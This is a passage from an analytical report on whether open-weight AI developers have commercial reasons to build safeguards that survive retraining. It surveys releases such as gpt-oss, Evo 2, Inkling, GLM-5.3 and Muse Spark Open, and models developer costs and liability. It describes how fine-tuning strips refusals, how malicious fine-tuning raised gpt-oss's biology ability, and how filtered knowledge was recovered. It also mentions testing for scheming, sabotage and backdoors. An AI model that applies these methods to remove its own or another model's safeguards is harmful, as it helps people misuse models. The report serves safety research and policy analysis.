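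Nobody knows much about what people do with these models, because the models run on private computers. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. Several users of the social network X said they had generated pornography. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended the refusal-removing tool to another member who wanted help with scam calls.

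Law-abiding people have reasons to want such models too. Security researchers can use them to study threats, and a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. The tool's maker objects more generally to a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Anyone who shares that view would presumably dislike even a narrow safeguard if it can't be removed.

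In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to ITPro's *Big tech faces an adapt or die predicament*, Hugging Face "was forced to use a Chinese-made model to stop the hack". The article doesn't explain why, but it was probably because closed models refused to help. Someone investigating an attack has to ask about working attack code, and a safeguard that checks only the request can't easily distinguish the investigator from the intruder.

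Hugging Face needed a model that understood computer attacks and was willing to discuss them, but this case doesn't show that defenders need models without any safeguards. A model with no knowledge of dangerous biological viruses would have worked just as well. A model whose developer had removed its hacking skills might have failed, and one whose refusals on security questions couldn't be removed would have helped no more than the closed models did.

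### Limits in a licence and limits in the weights

Customers of open models already live with some restrictions in many licences. The MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, but Meta's Muse Model License and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro each contain a revenue threshold.

There is little evidence on how buyers respond to restrictive licence terms. The 31% in Mozilla's survey who ranked licensing first were presumably deterred by some of them. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's wide adoption partly to its permissive licence, but they also credit its range of model sizes, and nobody has separated the two effects. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that companies will accept restrictions on a strong model, since many sell access to it even though its terms are strictest for those that do.

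That only weakly suggests that customers would accept a technical limit. Moonshot's threshold doesn't affect small companies, and a large one can negotiate. A limit built into the weights applies to everyone who downloads the file, including customers the developer would like to exempt. To exempt a customer, the developer would have to provide a different copy or retrain an unprotected version on its own servers.

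Licences and technical safeguards also restrain different people. A company with a legal department will usually obey a licence because the developer can sue it. Someone planning a crime will ignore the licence, and an anonymous hobbyist probably will too. A technical safeguard works without a court, so in principle it stops criminals as well as companies. Buyers who never intended to do what it prevents may even find it less trouble than a licence, since there is nothing to read or negotiate.

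### Which buyers would care

The table gives each group's likely reaction to the two main kinds of protection, and every entry is an inference. It assumes the protection works and does not noticeably lower the model's general ability, although current methods of resisting retraining often do lower it.

| Buyers | Narrow hazardous knowledge removed | Resistance to all retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General businesses that run the model unmodified | Goes unnoticed | Goes unnoticed |
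| Companies that retrain models for their products | Mostly goes unnoticed | Repels |
| Banks, hospitals and other regulated firms | Goes unnoticed, or attracts slightly | Attracts a few, repels those that retrain |
| Security teams | Repels if it covers hacking | Repels if it locks in refusals |
| Biology laboratories | Repels if it covers their field | Repels those that retrain |
| Hobbyists who want no refusals | Mostly goes unnoticed | Repels |

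The evidence is strongest for the first row. General businesses choose open models for price and privacy, and neither kind of protection takes these away. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss-120b, and it is still by far the most downloaded model of its size in Lambert and Brand's figures, though the filter was not very effective. But nothing suggests that these buyers would pay extra for protection. They would choose a protected model if it were the best or cheapest available, and drop it when a better one appeared.

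Regulated firms are the most plausible source of demand for tamper-resistant models. An AI consultant quoted by ITPro thinks open models suit these firms particularly well, because they can control where the model runs, who has access to it and when it changes. They also have more to fear from a model that misbehaves. In early 2025 McKinsey surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports that 62% named cybersecurity as a risk of open-source AI and 54% named regulatory compliance. Some organisations already commission outside evaluations of models or add guardrails to address such risks.

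But most of those worries have little to do with tamper resistance. A bank concerned about cybersecurity is probably thinking of leaked customer data or a flaw in the software around the model. It doesn't benefit directly from preventing a stranger from making another copy of the model give advice on weapons.

Protection might appeal to a regulated firm for two more specific reasons. First, it could guard against the firm's own mistakes, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records would want to be sure the model still won't tell a patient how to make a poison. That requires a safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning without preventing it, which few methods provide so far. Second, protection could come with useful documentation. IT Brew points out that buyers have to evaluate open-weight models rigorously because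 they can't see what is in the training data. A developer could answer some of a compliance officer's questions by publishing exactly what it had filtered out and how well the filter worked.

Security teams are the hardest group to please, because a safeguard would target the skill they need, and they can easily switch to unprotected models that are already free. Biology laboratories face a similar problem if the filter covers their field, but there are fewer of them, and they can supply the missing papers themselves. A developer that wanted to limit its losses should therefore filter out a few biological hazards rather than remove hacking skills.

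Hobbyists, perhaps surprisingly, may not mind a filter that removes a small area of virology. They would certainly reject a model whose refusals they couldn't remove. But if most of them want pornography, violent fiction or blunt answers, they could strip the refusals from a filtered model and get everything they were after. Only the few who wanted the missing knowledge would notice the gap, and a developer has no commercial reason to regret losing them.

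## Has any developer shipped a protected open model?

No company appears to have released a commercially competitive open model with a safeguard that outsiders have shown to survive retraining. Some have taken partial measures. OpenAI and Moonshot removed hazardous material from their training data, and the developers of the biology model Evo 2 left dangerous viruses out of theirs. Thinking Machines, Z.ai and Meta relied on refusals, testing before release, or temporarily withholding the weights.

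A release counts as protected if it carries a safeguard meant to survive retraining. Because this definition depends only on the developer's intent, it also matters whether anyone has tried to remove the safeguard and how hard it was. The clearest example is the set of filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, but these are small research models that don't compete with Qwen or Kimi for customers.

### What OpenAI took out of gpt-oss

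OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters. On tests of coding and tool use, it scored nearly as well as o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI was selling at the time.

OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused filters from its earlier GPT-4o model that target material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card's pretraining section gives no figure for how much text the filters removed. OpenAI also cut the text from several biology datasets by about half, according to a companion study by its staff, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

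OpenAI also gave the model ordinary refusal training. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. OpenAI did not expect the refusals to last and warned in the card that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past them.

It is harder to tell whether the changes to the training data did anything. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They first trained both models to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on general tests, so gpt-oss should have fallen behind on biology if the halving had worked, but it kept up.

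This suggests that OpenAI's changes achieved little, but it is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. The comparison tests the effect of halving the number of biology papers in the training data and doesn't isolate the effect of the weapons filters. Halving the number still leaves many papers, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* were meant to remove all the hazardous ones. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that hid a small effect.

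### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before publishing the weights, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's internal system for training its reasoning models.

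Some further training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model still did as well as before on a hard science exam. The team then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

OpenAI compared the biology version with a version of o3, a stronger closed model, that it had trained not to refuse. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On separate tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average.

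The comparison with other open models was closer. The biology version generally outscored DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, and clearly led on one test of troubleshooting real laboratory work. But the team hadn't given the rival models the same harmful training, so the real differences were probably smaller.

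Training for hacking achieved much less. The model improved slightly on professional-level security puzzles, but within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. They also note that gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests, so its refusals offered no protection here even before anyone tampered with them.

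OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" capability level for each type of hazard. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both biology and hacking, even after the harmful training. OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent.

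This was an unusually thorough test for an open release, but it mainly measured what the model could do without its refusals, not how well the filtering would withstand attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made it more capable, but they didn't try this. It is the obvious way to attack a filter, and O'Brien and colleagues used it to test their own.

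OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that the model wasn't dangerous enough to withhold, even without its refusals. That argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology in July 2025, a month before gpt-oss came out. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. Developers would then probably need new approaches, they thought, such as stopping users from tuning a model toward certain tasks.

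The argument also depended on what rivals had already released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the comparison, and they were good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced what open models could do.

Users had little reason to notice the filtering, and it didn't stop gpt-oss from becoming popular. OpenAI's name, the free licence and the model's modest hardware needs (the larger version fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip) could each explain much of its success.

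### Why the Future of Life Institute found no protection

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, compared how eight AI companies protect their models' weights. Its entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss reads "No tamper-resistant safeguards," and it reached the same verdict on the six other companies that had published model weights. Their models included Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Anthropic, the eighth company, had not published any weights.

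OpenAI received the same verdict as companies that may have filtered nothing. The verdict is clearly right for refusals, since OpenAI's own staff removed them and left the model's abilities intact. It is less clearly right for filtering, because a good filter is a tamper-resistant safeguard even if nobody advertises it as one.

The institute cites the model's Hugging Face page as evidence, so it was probably looking for a declared feature rather than running its own experiment. The model card is reasonable evidence that OpenAI at least attempted something durable, but the companion study could be read as showing that the attempt had no visible effect. gpt-oss is a partly protected release at best. OpenAI took the right kind of measure but has not shown that the measure left the model without any dangerous knowledge, or that an attacker would struggle to put that knowledge back.

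### Biology models without the viruses

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its collaborators went further than OpenAI with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Biologists can use it to predict the effects of a mutation or to propose new sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data, then published the weights in early 2025.

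Evo 2 is a protected release by intent, because the omission was meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the published model. The protection has not held up well. Scale and its partners found that common techniques can recover harmful knowledge from the model, and Maiwald and colleagues needed few resources to undo similar filtering in protein models.

Evo 2 is limited evidence about customers. Its users are mostly scientists, who don't choose between it and Kimi, and the Arc Institute, as a nonprofit, doesn't need to recover the cost of training from sales. The case does show that a developer will sometimes choose to make its product worse for a minority of legitimate users, in this case virologists with good reasons to want a model that works well on human viruses.

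### Inkling: testing instead of protection

Thinking Machines, the company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. The company's launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), presents the model as a good base for customers to adapt. A filter is the kind of protection that would suit such a product.

Thinking Machines may have protected its Inkling model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists "filtering" among the data preparation steps, to remove junk or "to advance safety or other objectives". It doesn't say what was removed for safety or how the company checked the result, so an outsider can't tell whether the filtering was a serious attempt to keep knowledge of weapons out of the model or routine cleaning of web pages.

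The company is much more specific about its tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst capabilities, and outside testing by four organisations:

- FAR.AI tried to get the model to help with weapons and hacking.
- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users, for example people at risk of suicide.
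- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines also tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what other open models already offered.

OpenAI made broadly the same argument for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines sets a stricter standard in one respect, because it doesn't think it's enough for a model to add nothing to what open models can do. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use.

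Neither the tests nor the conclusion covers whether the safeguards last. On one test of resistance to harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0% in the company's own table, ahead of five other open models that scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. But that result is for the model as shipped. The model card recommends that developers add outside filters because Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and anyone running the weights at home can leave those filters out.

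Thinking Machines is interested in whether a developer can remove a model's dangerous capabilities while keeping its general intelligence. It suggests carefully selecting pretraining data or using later training to do this, and calls the idea "an active research question rather than an established solution".

Thinking Machines has since offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its fine-tuning platform. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company asks for work on filters that catch hazardous data without discarding much harmless science, and on safety training that survives both deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning. It would also welcome evidence that such training can't work. The grants suggest that the company probably doesn't have a protected model ready to sell, but might use a protection method that worked.

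Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Developers who filter web pages and then train on another model's answers may reintroduce some of the knowledge they removed. There is no evidence that this happened with Inkling, but any developer who wants to filter properly would have to check model-generated data too.

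Thinking Machines previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, alongside Inkling but held back its weights until it had finished testing. It published them about two weeks later, on 30 July. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same kinds of tests and the same conclusion. Inkling-Small scored 40 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used at the time, against 41 for Inkling, and its compressed version can run on one Nvidia B300 chip, where Inkling needs four. More people could therefore run a model nearly as capable as Inkling, the kind of change in accessibility the company had said it would consider.

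Neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small counts as a protected release. Their developer tested both carefully and found them no worse than what was already available, but it hasn't described any safeguard designed to survive retraining.

### GLM-5.3: releasing a model in stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because it was concerned that the model's skills could help attackers as well as defenders. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its own servers. It published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

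A staged release can help even if the final download has no special protection. Suppose a new model is much better at finding flaws in software. Defenders who get it a few weeks early can find and repair some of those flaws before attackers get it. The developer can also postpone or cancel the final stage if early users discover something alarming, which is impossible once people have copies.

A delay is more useful against hacking than against biological weapons. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a few weeks of early access won't give a country new vaccines or better hospital ventilation. For biological weapons, removing the knowledge from the model seems more promising.

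Once the weights are released, the controls from the earlier stages no longer work. Tse and colleagues accept this and list durable safeguards among the open technical problems.

Their advice to developers is more demanding than the release they describe. They say developers need to simulate tampering before publishing a leading model's weights, and they rank filtering training data among the most durable defences available. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but they don't specify which evaluations Z.ai ran on it or claim that its safeguards would last. Z.ai helped write this account, so it is best read as the company's own description.

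Z.ai thus released GLM-5.3 cautiously, but the model was not protected. The release is still mildly encouraging commercially, because Z.ai was willing to delay a product in a crowded market and the model was among the four highest-scoring open models on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. A developer that delays a release loses some time in the lead, but customers who download the model afterwards get everything they would have had without the delay.

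### Muse Spark Open: more safety training

Meta gave away the weights of its flagship Llama models, including Llama 4 Maverick in 2025, but launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. On 15 October 2026, it published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open.

Meta says it gave this version "additional safety post-training" because open weights raise concerns of their own. It evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its own safety framework and found that the model met the thresholds for release. It also reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report later. In the announcement, it does not explain why it kept the earlier versions closed.

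The extra training may well make the downloaded model refuse harmful requests more reliably. But refusals come from post-training, and attackers have repeatedly removed them from other models. Some kinds of post-training are meant to resist this, but in the announcement Meta neither claims to have used any of them nor describes a test in which someone retrained the model to remove its safeguards. A high score for the unmodified model can't replace such a test, since gpt-oss refused every question about biological threats before it was modified and almost none afterward.

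Meta also advertises how easily developers can customise the model, and recommends software for tuning it further. That would be strange if the model strongly resisted retraining. A safeguard that blocked only harmful changes would be compatible with this marketing, but it would be a major technical advance, and Meta would presumably have mentioned it.

Meta also promotes Muse Spark Open as the first model of its class that can run on a desktop, using two of Apple's Mac Studio computers, which makes the missing test more important. Tse and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced attackers. Retraining a model still takes much more hardware than running one. But if someone with a large budget publishes a version without safeguards, people with two expensive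 desktop computers might be able to use it in private.

Based on the announcement, Muse Spark Open doesn't count as a protected release. That could change if Meta's fuller evaluation shows that the new safeguards withstand a serious attempt to remove them through further training.

### What the cases show about sales

Kimi K3.1 Pro also belongs on the list, because Moonshot says it cut hacking data. The company's figures for the model's remaining hacking skill cover only the version it released, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore what was lost.

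| Release | Protection or precaution | What testing showed | Protected release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models, 2025 | Hazardous biology filtered out | Resisted retraining longer than other methods, but at low absolute cost to an attacker | Yes, for research only |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Dangerous viruses left out | Outside researchers could recover harmful knowledge | By intent, but it failed to hold |
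| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weapons data filtered, some biology data halved, refusals | OpenAI easily removed the refusals and did not test restoring the filtered data | Partly, with unproven durability |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small, 2026 | Refusals, some unspecified filtering | No material added risk, by the developer's account, even with refusals suppressed | No |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Vetted partners had access before the public | Developer completed unspecified safety evaluations | No |
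| Muse Spark Open, 2026 | Additional safety post-training | Strong safeguards by Meta's account, with no retraining test in its announcement | No, on present evidence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Some hacking data removed | Most of the skill remained, by Moonshot's figures | By intent, but weak |

These cases offer a little evidence that removing data doesn't ruin a model's commercial prospects. The most downloaded open model of its size came from a developer that filtered out weapons data, and the highest-scoring open model in November 2026 came from one that removed hacking data.

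But neither case is a fair test of demand for protection. Both measures left most of each model's abilities intact, so customers gave up very little. With a stronger filter on hacking, Moonshot might have lost some of its lead and some of the programmers who use Kimi. Customers also couldn't choose an otherwise identical version without the filtering, so nobody knows how many would have preferred it. They may have chosen gpt-oss because OpenAI made it and Kimi because it was the best.

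General resistance to retraining has no commercial record. None of the companies in the table claims to have sold an open model with it, so the popularity of gpt-oss doesn't show how customers who adapt models would react to it.

Either weak demand or immature technology could explain the shortage of protected models, so the shortage doesn't prove that nobody wants them. The people working on durable safeguards at Thinking Machines and Z.ai describe the problem as unsolved, and a developer can't find out whether customers will accept such a safeguard until it has one to offer.

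For filtering, a developer could tell the two apart at fairly low cost. It could train two versions of a medium-sized model, one with a strong biology filter and one without, and offer both to vetted business customers under the same licence and at the same price. If customers chose the filtered version about as often, or didn't care which one they got, the developer would know that the filter loses it few sales. The developer could keep the unfiltered version on its own servers to avoid releasing another unprotected model.

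## Why would a developer pay for protection when rivals do not?

A filter costs money even if it drives away no customers, and few customers would notice if the developer left it out. A developer will therefore pay for protection only if it gets something in return. How much it needs depends on how it earns money from a model it gives away and what it would do with the model if it couldn't protect it.

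### How a free model earns money

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk, quotes him and calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Developers who release open weights make their money from something else they sell.

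Hosting the model, as Moonshot does with Kimi, is the closest thing to selling it. This business is smaller than the popularity of open models suggests. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. Protection would barely affect hosting income unless it made the model worse overall.

According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*, Thinking Machines relies instead on Tinker, its fine-tuning service, which charges by the amount of training text, also works with Qwen and Llama, and lets customers download the resulting model. A biology filter would not affect this business, and general resistance to retraining could in theory help it. The company could publish weights that resist retraining and keep an ordinary copy on its own servers, so anyone who wanted to adapt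 the model would have to pay for Tinker.

But customers might not accept that. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) lists not depending on a single provider as one of the main attractions of open weights. Customers could fine-tune Qwen instead. If they downloaded their adapted version of Inkling, it would lose the protection.

Other developers release open models to help sell something else. Nvidia wants people to buy its chips, and IBM sells consulting and software. Alibaba and Google hope their models will bring customers to their cloud services. Protection would reduce this income only if it made the models less popular, although general resistance to fine-tuning might also reduce Nvidia's chip sales, since fine-tuning uses chips.

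Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which can pay for models that bring in little themselves. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) points out that open models can also weaken competitors that charge for access. A bank that runs Muse Spark Open on its own machines isn't paying OpenAI for the same work, and a virology filter wouldn't change that. General resistance to modification would do more damage, because Meta also benefits when outsiders improve its models and build products on them. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the main prize as becoming the default base for other companies' products, and a model that nobody can adapt is unlikely to become that.

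Some developers don't yet need to earn back what they spend. Venture capital funds many of them, and China subsidises companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through an $8 billion national fund.

### One developer's decision

Suppose a developer could release its model with or without protection. Let R be the income an unprotected release would bring from all these sources, s the share of it that protection would lose, and K the cost of building the protection. B is the private benefit, meaning whatever the protection is worth to the developer itself, such as fewer lawsuits. An unprotected release brings in R, and a protected one brings in (1 − s)R + B − K. Protection therefore pays only when

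B > sR + K.

If R is $100 million, s is 5% and K is $2 million, the developer loses $5 million in income and has $2 million in costs, so B must exceed $7 million.

These numbers are only illustrative. The figure for K is plausible for a filter, since the computation needed to filter data for a $50 million training run might cost about $400,000, leaving $1.6 million for experts and test data. But nobody has measured s, which can matter much more than K. The table keeps R at $100 million and K at $2 million. Its last column is for a developer that won't release the model unprotected, and V is the value of keeping the model closed.

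| Share of income lost (s) | Protected beats unprotected if B is above | Protected beats closed if V is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 million | $98 million + B |
| 5% | $7 million | $93 million + B |
| 20% | $22 million | $78 million + B |
| 50% | $52 million | $48 million + B |

A developer that sells mainly to banks and filters some virology out of its training data might be near the top of the table, while one that sells fine-tuning and publishes a model that resists fine-tuning might be at the bottom or below it.

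B leaves out most of the benefit to society. If a safeguard prevents an attack that would have cost $1 billion, the developer saves only the share it would have had to pay, which may be nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open releases, describes how releasing an AI model can benefit the developer even when it is bad for society, because the developer gains users or undercuts a rival while other people are harmed by misuse.

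### When the alternative is to keep the model closed

Now suppose the developer won't release the model without protection, perhaps because its own safety rules forbid it. It then compares a protected release with V, which includes income from subscriptions, data about how people use the model, and the value of having users depend on the company. V should also reflect the other options open to the developer, such as publishing a smaller model. A protected release wins when

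(1 − s)R + B − K > V.

With the same numbers as before, V must be less than 93 + B, in millions of dollars.

This is the stronger commercial argument because it can hold even if B is zero. A developer that could have released the model anyway gains only B from protection, but for one that couldn't, all the income from the release depends on protection. Suppose the closed model is worth $60 million and a protected release brings in $93 million. The developer gains $33 million, even if no customer pays extra for safety. If protection lost 20% of the income, the developer would still gain $18 million.

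V may be too high, though. If the models outside Mozilla's 20% are all closed, its figures imply that open models earn about a sixth as much for the same amount of text. A company that earns most of its money by selling access to a leading model, as Anthropic does, would probably give up far more than it gained. The argument fits companies that make their money in other ways or whose closed model sells poorly.

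The protection also has to be better in this case, because it has to change the developer's own judgement that the model is too dangerous to release. A filter that a well-supplied attacker can undo for $100 should not reassure a developer that keeps a model closed because someone might use it to make a weapon. A weak safeguard might still please some customers and so contribute to B.

Meta is the best evidence that developers face this choice. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Before adding safeguards to the first Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached its "high risk" category. It kept that model closed and, according to RedMonk, described it as "not suitable for open sourcing". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work,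 has since said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

The decision also has a commercial explanation. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* connected it to Meta's enormous spending on AI, which eventually has to start paying for itself. RedMonk thinks developers now delay publishing weights more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. Commercial and safety motives probably both played a part at Meta, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

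Meta's later behaviour weakens the example. Muse Spark Open met Meta's release criteria with extra safety training that Meta didn't claim would survive retraining, so the criteria apparently didn't require tamper resistance. A developer that can meet its own criteria with ordinary refusal training doesn't need to pay for tamper resistance.

OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests shows that it would hold back an open model for a while, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI then concluded that the model was safe enough to release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Such releases can remove a developer's reason for holding back, since its own model then adds less risk. A developer is therefore most likely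 to face a choice between releasing a protected model and keeping it closed when that model is more capable than the free alternatives.

### Would protection reduce liability?

Casper and colleagues, who want more research on safeguards for open models, concede that private companies' incentives to develop robust ones are "currently limited". Avoided liability is a candidate for B, but the law limits how much liability the original developer has to avoid. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy modified models are liable for them. The paper adds that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. A product liability claim is unlikely to deter someone who removes a model's safeguards at home to plan an attack.

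Customers could still make protection worth something to the developer. A hospital that is liable for its own fine-tuned model has reason to want safeguards that survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the developer might not receive any of the money the hospital saved.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this problem with a mathematical model in which a provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with competing firms over the price of access to its AI. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Safer AI saves them money, so they are willing to pay the provider more, but the provider may still spend too little because it collects only part of the benefit. For example, if $8 million of safety work would save the firms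 $10 million and the provider could collect half of that, it would lose $3 million by doing the work.

An open-weight developer is in a worse position, because customers can download the model without negotiating a fee. It could charge only those who also buy its hosting or support. Tsoy's result covers everyday errors rather than catastrophic misuse. The link between preventing harm and getting paid is weaker still for catastrophic misuse, because most of the victims aren't customers.

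Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads the customer firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In Tsoy's model, these firms make the AI safer by training it further on their own data. A safeguard that blocks attackers by resisting retraining in general might also prevent a careful customer from making its own version safer.

Avoiding liability is mostly a hypothetical benefit for the developer of a free model, because the documented legal risk falls on customers who modify and deploy the model. That would change if courts or new laws made the original developer pay for misuse it could have prevented.

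### Reputation, insurance and cautious buyers

A good reputation could be worth a lot to a company that sells other products. If criminals used its model in a deadly attack, the company might lose customers whether or not it was legally responsible. But protection helps a company's reputation only if people notice it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave OpenAI no credit for filtering gpt-oss.

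Some of the reputational benefit would also go to rivals. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. Preventing it would benefit every open-weight developer, including those that spent nothing on protection. No one has measured a gain or loss of sales that would show what a durable safeguard is worth to one developer.

Cheaper insurance is a more speculative benefit. An insurer covering a developer against misuse claims could charge less for a model with a strong safeguard, and the saving would count toward B. But the developer would have to face claims large enough to insure, and the insurer would need to know how long the safeguard would last. Neither condition is clearly met today, so a developer shouldn't include a large insurance saving in B.

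Demand for evidence about safety is better documented. Companies already evaluate open models or hire others to do it, and some buyers need especially strong assurance. Sequoia Capital argues that a downloaded model can't be proved free of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger. It considers that risk unacceptable for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Sequoia invests in AI companies and wants more American open models, but its technical point doesn't depend on that interest.

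These buyers want to know whether the supplier has tampered with the model, whereas tamper-resistant safeguards mainly protect against changes that strangers might make to their own copies. A full account of the training data would help buyers judge the supplier and the filter, but a defence ministry might be equally satisfied with good records of an unfiltered model. There is evidence that buyers want assurance, but no evidence that they pay more for protection against other people's misuse.

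### Can buyers tell strong protection from weak?

Suppose one developer spends $2 million on a filter that would take a skilled team months to undo, and another spends $50,000 on one that takes an afternoon to undo. Both advertise a "protected" model, and both models refuse the same dangerous questions when a customer tries them. A customer who can't tell the difference won't pay more for the better filter, so its developer ends up $1.95 million worse off than its rival and will probably spend less next time.

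Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which good cars leave the market because buyers can't recognise them. It fits open models well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that without common standards and transparency, outsiders can't verify whether developers have carried out their safety measures or whether they work. Buyers can't rely on developers' tests either, since outside testers have broken safeguards far sooner than the inventors' own results suggested.

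Shared tests could solve part of this. If an independent laboratory attacked every new open model the same way and published how much effort each one took to break, buyers could compare safeguards as easily as coding scores. TamperBench, the toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, is a start. In its out-of-the-box tests of Llama 3 and Qwen3, models with assistant training were more resistant than raw models in one family and less resistant in the other, so a buyer can't judge a model's durability just by knowing it had this training.

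Open models are easier to test independently because a tester can download the weights and attack them without the developer's help. But according to Casper and colleagues, some major developers don't consistently promise to refrain from legal action against well-meaning testers, and some impose legal or technical obstacles. A developer that wanted credit for strong protection could invite outside attacks and publish the results. Doing this would be riskier for a developer with weak protection.

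Test results would still need regular updating as attacks improved. Knowing how well a safeguard works also doesn't make a customer want it. A bank might read that one model resists misuse ten times as long as another and choose the cheaper one anyway. Shared tests would help most where someone, such as an insurer or a company's own board, already has a reason to insist on protection.

### Zuckerberg's case for wide distribution

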